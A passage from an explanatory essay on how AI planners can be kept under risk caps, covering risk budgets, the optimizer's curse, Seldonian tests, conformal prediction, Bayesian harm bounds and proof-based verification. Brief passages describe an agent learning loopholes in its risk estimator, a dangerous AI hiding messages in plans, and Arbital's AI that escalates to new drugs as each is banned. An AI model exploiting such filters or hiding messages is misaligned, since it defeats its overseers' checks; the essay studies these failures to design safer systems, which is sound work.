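Chong and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the policy that is best at the start stays best at every state it can reach, provided the limit changes to reflect what might have happened elsewhere. In Haviv's example, this change lowers the limit at the choice from 0.125 to 0.05, which rules out the $20 option again.

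A budget also prevents a planner from taking too much risk. Suppose the first part of a journey has a risk of 0.006 and ends without an accident. If the planner then applies a fresh cap of 0.01, it could choose a remaining route with a risk of 0.01, for a total of nearly 0.016. A budget of 0.01 for the whole journey would leave only 0.004. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) finds that existing techniques either exceed the required level of risk or are too cautious. It presents a planner that keeps replanning but obeys an upper limit on risk over an episode or a period of time. In two simulated environments, this planner was both safer and less cautious than several alternatives. The paper also demonstrates it on a self-driving heavy truck.

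Budgets have an awkward feature, though, which is that very unlikely situations can receive enormous allowances. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a storm, and the plan has a risk of 0.004 in normal weather. The planner can then set aside

(0.01 − 0.999 × 0.004)/0.001 ≈ 6

for the storm. Since no probability exceeds 1, the planner may do anything at all in a storm, including something certain to hurt somebody. Chong and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. Someone who wants to limit the chance of going broke may squander all the money after winning, because winning is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average. A designer can fix this by adding a separate cap for each situation. A cap of 0.03, for example, would still allow the cliff road.

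Ho and colleagues recommend a stricter rule. At every point in the task, the expected harm so far plus the expected harm still to come must be within the original cap. The planner can't approve a plan that includes the cliff road, because if the van had to use it, the expected harm would be 0.02, which is over the cap. It has to find another plan before the van leaves. The rule also excludes the coin toss, and Ho and colleagues prove that it never requires randomising. This suits a cap that is meant as a promise to the people on the road. However, the planner rejects some plans whose overall risk is no higher than that of plans it accepts.

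### A planner can prefer not to know

Reapplying a cap after new information can also give the planner a reason to avoid the information. For example, the shortcut over the old bridge passes the cap with an average harm of 0.0088, but there is a 0.2 chance that the bridge is weak and the harm is really 0.04. The shortcut takes five steps, while the long way round takes eight and has a harm of 0.003. An engineer offers to inspect the bridge, which would add no steps to the plan.

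| Inspection | Average number of steps | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Finds half of the weakened bridges, with no false alarms | 5.3 | 0.0051 |
| Finds every weakened bridge | 5.6 | 0.0014 |

If the engineer finds that the bridge is weak, the shortcut fails the filter and the van has to go the long way round. The planner would reject the inspection because it makes things worse by the planner's criterion, the number of steps, even though it would cut the risk of serious harm by more than four fifths.

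*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which information has negative value under probability thresholds, and perfect information is worth even less than partial information. In the table, likewise, the partial inspection is worth −0.3 steps and the perfect one −0.6. An agent that simply maximises expected value never loses from free information, because it can always ignore it.

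The dispute over Blau's example went on for years. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* treats the dilemma as one Blau only believed he had found. In 1985 Jagannathan recast the problem as maximising a utility function, which removes the anomaly. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse”* objects that the recast problem isn't equivalent to the original, so it doesn't refute Blau. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* uses a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within the threshold framework.

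The anomaly disappears if the vaccine planner applies the cap only once, to a policy that covers every possible inspection result. The policy "use the bridge whatever the engineer finds" still has a harm of 0.0088, so a free inspection can't increase the number of steps. But the planner may then send a driver over a bridge that the engineer has found to be weak. It seems better to keep applying the cap to the updated estimate and make the inspection compulsory, so that the planner can't choose to go without the result.

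### A hundred deliveries

Even if every delivery meets the cap, the risks add up. If each of 100 independent deliveries has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

| Number of deliveries | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The 63% figure depends on the accidents being independent. If all 100 vans had the same faulty brakes, the accidents would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one could then be much lower than 63%, but a bad year would have far more accidents.

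The designer can limit the overall risk without assuming independence by using *Boole's inequality*, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* cites earlier work that uses it to split a joint limit into individual ones. Split equally, a 1% limit across 100 deliveries becomes a 0.01% limit on each, and all four of the original vaccine plans fail to meet it.

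The clinic may have to accept a higher total. Over 100 deliveries, plan B (the van with backup) has a 33% chance of causing at least one serious harm, and plan D (the two vans with checks) has a 26% chance. The planner ignored the difference of 0.001 on a single delivery, but over all 100, choosing B saves 300 steps and adds seven percentage points to the chance of serious harm. A designer who thinks about the whole year might well prefer D.

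The tasks could also share one budget, so that an urgent delivery can use more than an equal share. But the budget may then be used up by the time a clinic asks for vaccine in December. Whatever the division, the limit should apply to a period of time instead of a number of tasks. Otherwise a planner could split one journey with a 3% risk into three tasks with a 1% risk each.

### Passing a target from state to state

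SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed an algorithm that keeps several thresholds in view over many steps. The agent's goal is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measures. For example, it might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* calls this an *aspiration set*. Probabilities can also be totals, if the agent counts 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The vaccine planner's thresholds on success and harm would become the set

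[0.95, 1] × [0, 0.01]

An agent can meet a target on average even when every possible outcome is terrible. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. If the agent tossed a suitably weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, the expected temperature would be exactly right. The paper's algorithm is designed to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions.

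Before it starts, the agent works out what it can achieve from each state. With one measure, it calculates the largest and smallest expected totals it could reach. With *d* measures, it finds *d* + 1 reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a *simplex*, which is a triangle when *d* is 2. By mixing these policies, the agent can reach any point inside the simplex. At each step, it then does the following:

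1. For each action, it moves the current target set towards the totals that the action can reach, shrinking the set if necessary, until it fits. Each action now has its own target.
2. It chooses one action freely, using safety criteria, and some others whose totals lie in different directions from the target.
3. It gives each of these actions a probability, so that the average of their targets lies inside the current target. The freely chosen action gets as much of the probability as possible.
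4. It draws an action, carries it out and observes the new state.
5. It converts that action's target into a target for the new state, again by moving and shrinking it, and repeats the process until the task ends.

A shopping example in *Aspiration-based designs 2* uses a single number as the target. The agent wants to bring home an expected 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

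| Action | Expected apples it can reach | Target after choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the agent considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, which averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples. If it considers public transport instead, it takes it for certain, because that option can also average 2.5. Public transport gets it to the market with probability 2/3, so its target on arrival rises to 3.75, because 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. The same calculation turned the risk cap of 0.01 into an allowance of 0.02 for the cliff road.

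The expected totals are guaranteed to be in the target set if the agent could reach the set at the start and its world model gives the correct probabilities. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, relying on the fact that each target is reachable and averages out to the one before. The guarantee applies only to averages. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one on average. It may decide by tossing a coin each day, in which case it ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time.

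If the goal is an expected total of *at least* some number, the targets for later states may stop short of the maximum, so the agent avoids maximising more often than an ordinary satisficer would. When the measure is harm, this feature can force the agent to take avoidable risks. Suppose that harm is the only measure in the village example, and the target is 0 to 0.01. The algorithm normally moves a target by its centre, which rises from 0.005 to 0.01 when there is no nurse, so the target becomes 0.005 to 0.015. Stopping in the village has a harm of 0, which is below this range, so the agent has to take the cliff road at least a quarter of the time, even if the safety criteria favour stopping. The algorithm also allows the target to be moved by its lower end, which would avoid this problem.

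The agent uses safety criteria to choose among the actions that still let it meet the target. One criterion is the *disordering potential* of a state, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it tried. Another compares the agent's behaviour with a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* also suggests applying some criteria as filters, one after another, then drawing an action at random according to the last criterion.

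Simple criteria can fail badly when an agent uses them to look only one step ahead. In the project's example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep the agent's target away from the extremes makes it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A criterion meant to keep each day's harvest moderate makes it do nothing for four days, then harvest the maximum on the last two.

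*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* assumes a world model with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully and never revisits. It illustrates the algorithm with a ten-step run on a 5-by-5 grid with two measures, in which the target shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original set. The other tests counted the attempts needed to find reference policies, using 1,000 random decision trees for each number of measures *d* from one to eight. The search took fewer than 2*d* + 1 attempts on average. None of these tests compares the agent's safety with a maximiser's.

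## What a filter guarantees when its estimates can be wrong

SatisfIA's guarantee holds only if the world model gives the correct probabilities. Even when they are wrong, a filter still guarantees that the plan it returns meets every threshold according to the planner's own estimates. If the planner sends the van with backup, it estimated the van's harm at 0.01 or less, but the people on the road care about the true harm, which may be higher.

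Part of the guarantee still holds if the errors are small. If no harm estimate is more than 0.005 too low, a planner with a cap of 0.005 never returns a plan with a true harm above 0.01. Plans B and D still pass, with estimates of 0.004 and 0.003. But the planner could pick any candidate plan, however strange, so the limit on errors has to hold for all of them, and a model that is right about 99% of plans may not be good enough.

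### How a search collects false passes

A *false pass* is a plan that the filter accepts even though it actually misses a threshold. Suppose a search generates 1,200 candidate plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, meaning that their true harm is above the cap. If the filter passes all 200 harmless plans and 1% of the harmful ones, 10 of the 210 passing plans are false passes.

If the ranking criterion is unrelated to harm, the planner picks a harmful plan 10/210 = 4.8% of the time. If the harmful plans are the simplest, a planner that ranks by simplicity picks one every time. For cases in between, if each harmful plan is *k* times as likely to rank first as each harmless plan, the chance of picking a harmful plan is 10*k*/(10*k* + 200).

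| *k* | Chance that the planner picks a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |

A high *k* isn't far-fetched for a step count. Leaving out the brake check makes a plan both shorter and more dangerous.

A better filter may not help much. If it passes only 0.1% of the harmful plans, one harmful plan remains among 201 passing plans, and a ranking unrelated to harm picks it 0.5% of the time. But if that plan is the simplest, a planner that ranks by simplicity picks it every time. When harmful plans are simpler than harmless ones, the filter has to catch all of them, which gets harder as the search grows. If the filter misses each harmful plan independently with a probability of 1%, it catches all of 10 harmful plans 90% of the time, all of 100 harmful plans 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 about once in 23,000 tries.

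A bigger search can also make the planner more likely to pick a harmful plan when the ranking is unrelated to harm. Suppose the search finds 100,000 harmful plans and still only 200 harmless ones, as might happen with a very hard task. The filter then passes 1,000 harmful plans, and the planner picks a harmful plan 83% of the time.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives the worst case for an algorithm that keeps every option it is 95% confident is safe, then maximises something else among them. If the chance of error for each option is *δ* and there are *N* options, the chance of choosing an unsafe one can be as large as min{1, *δN*}. At 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05, so this chance can reach 1 with 20 options.

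### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows a related problem in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option probably ranked first partly because its estimate was too high.

Their simplest example has three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay drawing on a textbook by Russell and Norvig, gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

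The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their original figures, which had made it shrink too quickly:

| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's value is on average about half a standard deviation below its estimate. So the curse makes the chosen option's estimate too high on average, without making the choice a mistake. This bias matters a lot when a planner compares that estimate with a fixed cap.

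Filtering can also lead to overvaluation. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks calls this the most general of several such curses and regards them all as statistical artefacts.

### When ranking by something else helps

Suppose every candidate plan has a true harm of 0.012, so that none should pass a cap of 0.01. The estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. About 16% of the plans pass by luck, and their average estimate is about 0.009. A planner that ranks them by an unrelated criterion therefore underestimates the harm of its chosen plan by about 0.003, however many candidates there are. A planner that picks the lowest estimated harm does worse as the search grows:

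| Number of candidates | Average underestimate if the planner picks the lowest estimated harm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0017 |
| 30 | 0.0041 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 |

Ranking by a measure other than estimated harm lessens the curse because the planner then selects for low harm estimates only at the filter. But this works only if the measure is unrelated to the errors in those estimates. For example, a world model that assumes all brakes are sound underestimates the harm of plans without a brake check. Those plans are also shorter, so ranking by fewest steps favours them.

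A smaller underestimate also doesn't always mean less harm. In this example, the true harm is 0.012 whichever plan the planner picks. When true harm varies and the errors are small, picking the plan with the lowest estimate tends to give a safer plan. If most harmless plans have estimates near 0.003 and most false passes have estimates just under 0.01, ranking by estimated harm avoids nearly all the false passes. Ranking this way does badly when the model makes a few huge errors. For example, if the model leaves out a crowd and therefore estimates zero harm for a plan that involves driving through it, that plan would rank first.

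Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. Suppose the true harm of such plans is known to average 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the planner's estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The planner should then move each estimate halfway towards 0.012. An estimate of 0.009 becomes 0.0105, which exceeds the cap, and only plans with original estimates of 0.008 or less pass.

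*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions another paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such methods can estimate the average and the spread from the options themselves. If the resulting probabilities are right, they remain right after the planner selects a plan, however many plans it considered. But the adjustment has to use everything that affects the ranking. In the 1,200-plan example, 4.8% of all passing plans are harmful, but every passing plan with three steps might be harmful. A planner that ranks by number of steps therefore needs to account for that number when it estimates harm.

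### The cost of simulating every candidate

If the errors come from running too few simulations, the planner can run more. Suppose it simulates a plan *m* times, with each run independent of the others, and serious harm occurs in a fraction *ĥ* of them. Let *h* be the probability of harm in the simulator. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a limit on how likely it is that *ĥ* is too low by at least *ε*:

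*P*(*h* − *ĥ* ≥ *ε*) ≤ *e*<sup>−2*mε*²</sup>

To keep this probability at or below *δ*, the planner needs

*m* ≥ ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05, so *m* is ln(20)/0.0002, or 14,979 runs.

That covers one plan fixed in advance. If the planner picks from *N* plans after seeing the results, the limit has to hold for all of them together. By Boole's inequality (also called the *union bound*), it's enough to allow each plan an error probability of *δ*/*N*, which changes the formula to

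*m* ≥ ln(*N*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

| Number of plans | Runs for each plan | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,979 | 14,979 |
| 100 | 38,005 | 3.8 million |
| 10,000 | 61,031 | 610 million |
| 1,000,000 | 84,057 | 84 billion |

The number of runs needed for each plan grows slowly, with the logarithm of *N*. Covering all 10<sup>15</sup> five-step sequences drawn from 1,000 basic actions would take only 187,673 runs per sequence, but the total, about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> runs, would be impractical.

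An error of 0.01 is also too large for a harm cap of 0.01, because the planner would have to reject every plan that caused harm in even one run. Plan B, with a harm probability of 0.004, is under the cap but would be rejected because it would cause harm in about 60 of 14,979 runs. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many runs, which is 59,915 for one plan or 244,122 for each of 10,000 plans.

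The planner could use fewer runs if it accepted only plans that cause no harm in 299 runs. A plan whose probability of harm is above 0.01 would pass this test less than 5% of the time, as in the example of the couriers with 300 accident-free trips. With 10,000 plans, each would need 1,215 harmless runs to keep the chance that any such plan passes below 5%. But plan B would pass the 299-run test only 30% of the time and the 1,215-run test less than 1% of the time, so the planner would reject many good plans.

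None of these figures accounts for errors in the simulator. If the simulator has no ice on its roads, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the harm on roads without ice. A plan with a simulated harm of 0.002 and a true harm of 0.02 is as likely to pass after 61,031 runs as after 14,979. To guarantee anything about the real delivery, the designer also needs a limit on how far the simulated harm can be from the true harm, and simulations can't provide that limit.

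### Testing only the chosen plan

The planner can avoid most of this problem by choosing a plan with one set of data and testing it with another. *Cross-fitting* uses a similar idea to estimate the value of a winning option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to correct for selection and finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while resampling methods often have low errors when they differ moderately.

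Thomas and colleagues build safety tests around this separation. They call their algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. If *D* is the data, *a*(*D*) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and *g* measures undesirable behaviour so that anything above 0 is unacceptable, the algorithm must satisfy

*P*(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The probability is over the data. Any particular solution is either acceptable or not. With *δ* = 0.05, if someone collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, it should return an unacceptable solution for at most about 5% of them.

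One of their algorithms, which fits a straight line to data, works like this:

1. Put 20% of the data in one set and 80% in another.
2. Use the first set to find the candidate that seems most accurate among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second set to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if that limit is acceptable. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

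Because the second set plays no part in choosing the candidate, a lucky result in the first set can't help the candidate pass. In the 1,200-plan example, suppose the harmful plans are the simplest, so the planner always picks one. If it then tests its choice on fresh data, where a harmful plan has at most a 5% chance of passing, it returns a harmful plan at most 5% of the time. The ranking can't raise this figure. The drawback is that the planner returns no plan the rest of the time.

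Trying the next plan on the list whenever one fails raises the chance of accepting a false pass. If all ten false passes rank above the harmless plans, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%. A planner that allows ten attempts should limit the error probability of each to 0.005, which raises the number of simulations for each plan from 14,979 to 26,492. This still takes far less computation than testing every candidate. All ten plans can share the same simulated days, provided the planner fixes the list before it looks at the test results.

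Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the research, puts the difference at roughly 0.3 points on a 4-point scale. Two Seldonian variants kept the difference within the required 0.05 and never returned "No Solution Found".

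In a second experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms enforced all five without much loss of accuracy. Two existing methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

The third experiment used a simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm penalised low blood sugar in its score, but it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues offer these results as a proof of principle, not as a method to use on patients.

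The diabetes result supports the earlier case for thresholds over weights, but also shows that part of the benefit comes from the test. With noisy estimates, either a penalty or a threshold can still select a harmful option that looks good by chance.

The guarantee holds only if the test data are representative of the situations in which the plan will be used. A hundred thousand trips in the dry season are weak evidence about trips in the rainy season. The guarantee also depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality makes few assumptions but is often too cautious, so Thomas and colleagues also use Student's *t*-test, which needs less data but holds only approximately. They call the versions that use the *t*-test "quasi-Seldonian".

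Each threshold has its own error probability, and these can add up. If the vaccine planner tests all three thresholds at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that the plan meets all of them is only 85%. Returning "No Solution Found" is harmless mainly when there is a fallback, such as the clinic's usual courier. The method doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

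### Prediction sets for cautious decisions

A test on held-out data can also cover all the plans at once if it checks predictions about the world instead of the plans. *Conformal prediction* does this by using held-out data to turn any predictive model's predictions into sets of possible outcomes that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that the best rule for a cautious decision maker who knows only how often these sets contain the truth is *max-min*. Like minimax, this rule chooses by the worst case, but it considers only the outcomes in the set.

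Suppose the roads to the clinic may be dry, wet or flooded, and the number of doses that arrive depends on the plan:

| Plan | Dry | Wet | Flooded | Worst case if the set is dry or wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Motorcycle | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Boat | 70 | 70 | 95 | 70 |

If today's prediction set contains "dry" and "wet", max-min selects the van, whose worst case over the set is 90 doses. If the set also contains "flooded", max-min selects the boat, whose worst case is 70. When the sets contain the true road conditions on at least 95% of days, the selected plan delivers at least its worst-case number of doses on at least 95% of days. This holds however many plans the planner compares, because every plan does at least as well as its worst case whenever the true conditions are in the set.

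Kiyani and colleagues write the guarantee as

*P*(*u*(*a*(*X*), *Y*) ≥ *ν*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *X* is what the decision maker observes, *a*(*X*) is the action it takes, *Y* is the true outcome, *u* is the utility and *ν*(*X*) is the promised minimum. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, designs the sets to make the promised minimum as high as possible on average. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave a better balance of safety and utility than several other conformal methods.

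This rule fixes the confidence and maximises the promise, whereas the vaccine planner fixes both and then minimises the number of steps. The planner could still use the sets, for instance by accepting any plan whose promise is at least 90 doses and picking the shortest.

The 95% is an average over days, and the failures may cluster. If a fifth of days are rainy, the sets could be right on every dry day but only 75% of rainy days and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also depends on the table of results being correct. If the van loses half its doses on wet roads and the table doesn't show this, even a perfect forecast of the roads won't help.

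### Harm bounds across plausible models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole theories of how the world works. It starts from a rule like the strict one for the old bridge, under which a plan has to meet the cap in every model. If one of the theories is right, the true harm is no higher than the highest harm that any of them predicts.

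Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by their *posterior probabilities*, which combine how plausible a theory was to begin with and how well it fits the data. Their first result assumes that all the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. The planner picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted harm is at least as high as the true harm, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. For the old bridge, the products are 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 if the bridge is sound and 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 if floods have weakened it. The planner therefore uses the weakened-bridge estimate of 0.04 and rejects the shortcut, even though the weighted average of 0.0088 is under the cap.

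The second result drops the assumption about the data, which matters for a planner whose actions affect what it observes. The planner lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and those above it. Its estimate of an action's harm is the highest that any kept theory predicts. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimate is never below the true harm for any action.

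A bound that covers every action at once has a big advantage over the union bound. If the true theory is among those the planner keeps, no plan's true harm exceeds its bound, regardless of how many plans the planner compares or how it ranks them.

A stronger guarantee requires a lower *α*, which makes the planner more cautious. With *α* = 0.3, the planner drops the weakened-bridge model, since 0.2 is less than 0.3, and approves the shortcut. With *α* = 0.1, it keeps the model and rejects the shortcut. If the true model had an initial probability of 0.2 and the designer wants *δ* = 0.05, *α* has to be below 0.01. With a million equally probable models, *α* would have to be below 0.00000005, and the planner would keep almost any model that the data hadn't firmly ruled out. The guarantee also fails if the true model isn't on the list.

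Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward of each action, and the game explodes if a reward is too high. Each game lasts up to 25 steps, and the agent learns about the hidden string as it plays. They compared four ways of estimating harm, over 10,000 games:

| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
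| Average over theories | No explosions with a strict cap, frequent ones with a loose cap |
| First bound | Very cautious, though the game breaks its assumptions |
| Second bound | Rejects almost everything when *α* is near 0, rarely rejects anything when *α* is near 1 |
| True probability | Almost no explosions with a strict enough cap, many with a cap of 0.1 |

For intermediate values of *α*, the second bound did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally probable at the start, so the guarantee is meaningless once *α* exceeds 1/1,024. The game therefore gives little evidence that the bound can be both guaranteed and useful. With a cap of 0.1, even using the true probabilities wasn't enough to prevent explosions, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

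The planner also has to calculate these bounds, which requires finding the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk. This is a hard search problem, and a neural network that approximates the answer will make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If it has, the estimator's errors are no longer random, because the agent's search for plans favors those that the filter wrongly passes.

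### Proving that a plan meets a specification

A more ambitious approach is to require a proof. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a world model, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification. For the vaccine planner, the specification might cap the probability of serious harm at 0.01, and the filter would pass only plans proven to stay within that limit.

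In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple prefers proofs to tests because a test covers only some of the situations a system could meet, while a proof can cover all the situations in the model. He expects plans for the most important tasks to be too complex for people to check, so people would instead check the model's concepts and the specification, which he thinks are much simpler. An AI system would search for a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof.

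The proof can't show that a disaster is impossible, because nobody has enough information about the world. It can show that the probability is below some limit according to the model. One way to do this is to group similar situations together and use the worst figures in each group. Suppose the probability of wet roads is between 0.2 and 0.3, the harm on wet roads is at most 0.015, and the harm on dry roads is at most 0.002. The total harm is then at most

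0.3 × 0.015 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0059

so the plan passes a cap of 0.01. If the verifier puts all weather in one group, the only limit it can prove is 0.015, and the plan fails. Both limits are correct, but only the first is tight enough to be useful.

A commenter on Dalrymple's essay doubted that this could work for a realistic world model, even in principle, because there are too many situations to check, and grouping them to make the problem smaller loses precision. Dalrymple agreed that tighter limits take more computing time, but argued that loose limits can still be correct, so the result would be a plan nobody uses rather than a catastrophe. He didn't expect existing methods to scale well. He thought powerful AI would have to help find the proofs, and that the hardest part was creating a framework for building the world models.

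Dalrymple's proposal shares several features with the vaccine planner. It would cap the score for success at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, and penalise departures from what would happen if no powerful AI acted. Dalrymple has another reason to prefer simple plans, since limiting a plan's complexity leaves less room for a dangerous AI to hide messages in it.

If the verifier works correctly, the filter has no false passes according to the model, however many plans the search generates. Any false pass must come from a mistake in the model or the specification. A planner that searches widely for short plans may still find one that passes because of such a mistake, and its proof would look as convincing as any other. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the proposal.

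## Harmful plans that pass the filter

A perfect world model wouldn't make the filter safe. Suppose from here on that every estimate is exactly right, so a plan with an estimated harm of 0.004 has a 0.4% chance of causing the kind of harm the planner measures. The plan may still cause another kind of harm, or cause harm after the period the estimate covers. Such a plan isn't a false pass, because it meets every threshold, and more simulations of the same measure wouldn't catch it.

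### The nearest plan that isn't forbidden

Suppose the vaccine planner's harm measure counts only road accidents during the delivery. The district's only ambulance is fast and refrigerated, and a plan that takes it for the day needs two steps. That plan passes every threshold and ranks above plan B, the van with backup, which needs five. Anyone who has a heart attack that afternoon will have to wait, but the planner's measure doesn't count this as harm.

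The designers spot the plan in time and forbid the planner to use the ambulance. Here is what might follow:

| What the designers forbid | Shortest passing plan | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Take the ambulance | 2 |
| Using the ambulance | Take the blood bank's van | 3 |
| Using any emergency vehicle | Hire the ambulance's driver for the day | 4 |
| Using emergency vehicles or their staff | Plan B | 5 |

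Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if designers add a penalty to exclude a system's top-ranked option, the system may next choose the most similar option that avoids the penalty. In its example, an AI whose goal is human happiness tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it starts to research a new one. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine to give the drug, to pay people to do it, and to plan an advertising campaign for heroin. Each patch seems to work until the AI becomes capable of considering more options.

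A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because the new option doesn't incur the penalty. For the same reason, the filter's infinite penalty for failing a threshold gives no protection here.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the behaviour designers ban was probably a high-value one by the AI's own measure. Whatever made it score well is likely to be present in similar behaviour too, so the AI's next choice is likely to resemble the banned one. In a planner that filters first, the ranking criterion favours these similar plans. Taking the ambulance was a short plan because the emergency services keep refrigerated vehicles and trained drivers ready, and the next two plans were short for the same reason.

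Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect the problem. First, the system searches for options by their consequences, or by another criterion that similar options also meet. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of a bad option. Third, the designers can't give the system an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check all nine squares. Chess fails the third, because a program can recognise checkmate exactly, however many positions there are. The vaccine delivery meets all three. Even after the last patch in the table, a better search might find a four-step plan that uses the diesel for the hospital's generator.

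A critic in the discussion of Arbital's article agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He argued that sensible people won't build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design is obviously hopeless. He may be right about improvised penalties, but his argument gives little reassurance about a filter, which minimises steps and rules out only what its designers thought to measure.

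Arbital recommends letting the AI act only within categories that people have actively approved, rather than in any category not listed as bad. The vaccine planner might be allowed to use the clinic's own vans, paved roads and paid volunteers. It could then never take the ambulance or the diesel, but it also couldn't use a boat when the roads flood unless somebody had approved boats. Approved actions can also combine badly, for example if the planner hires so many volunteers that the clinic has nobody left to give the injections.

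### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about what an optimiser does to anything its goal leaves out. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. The robot can't increase every attribute at once because resources are limited.

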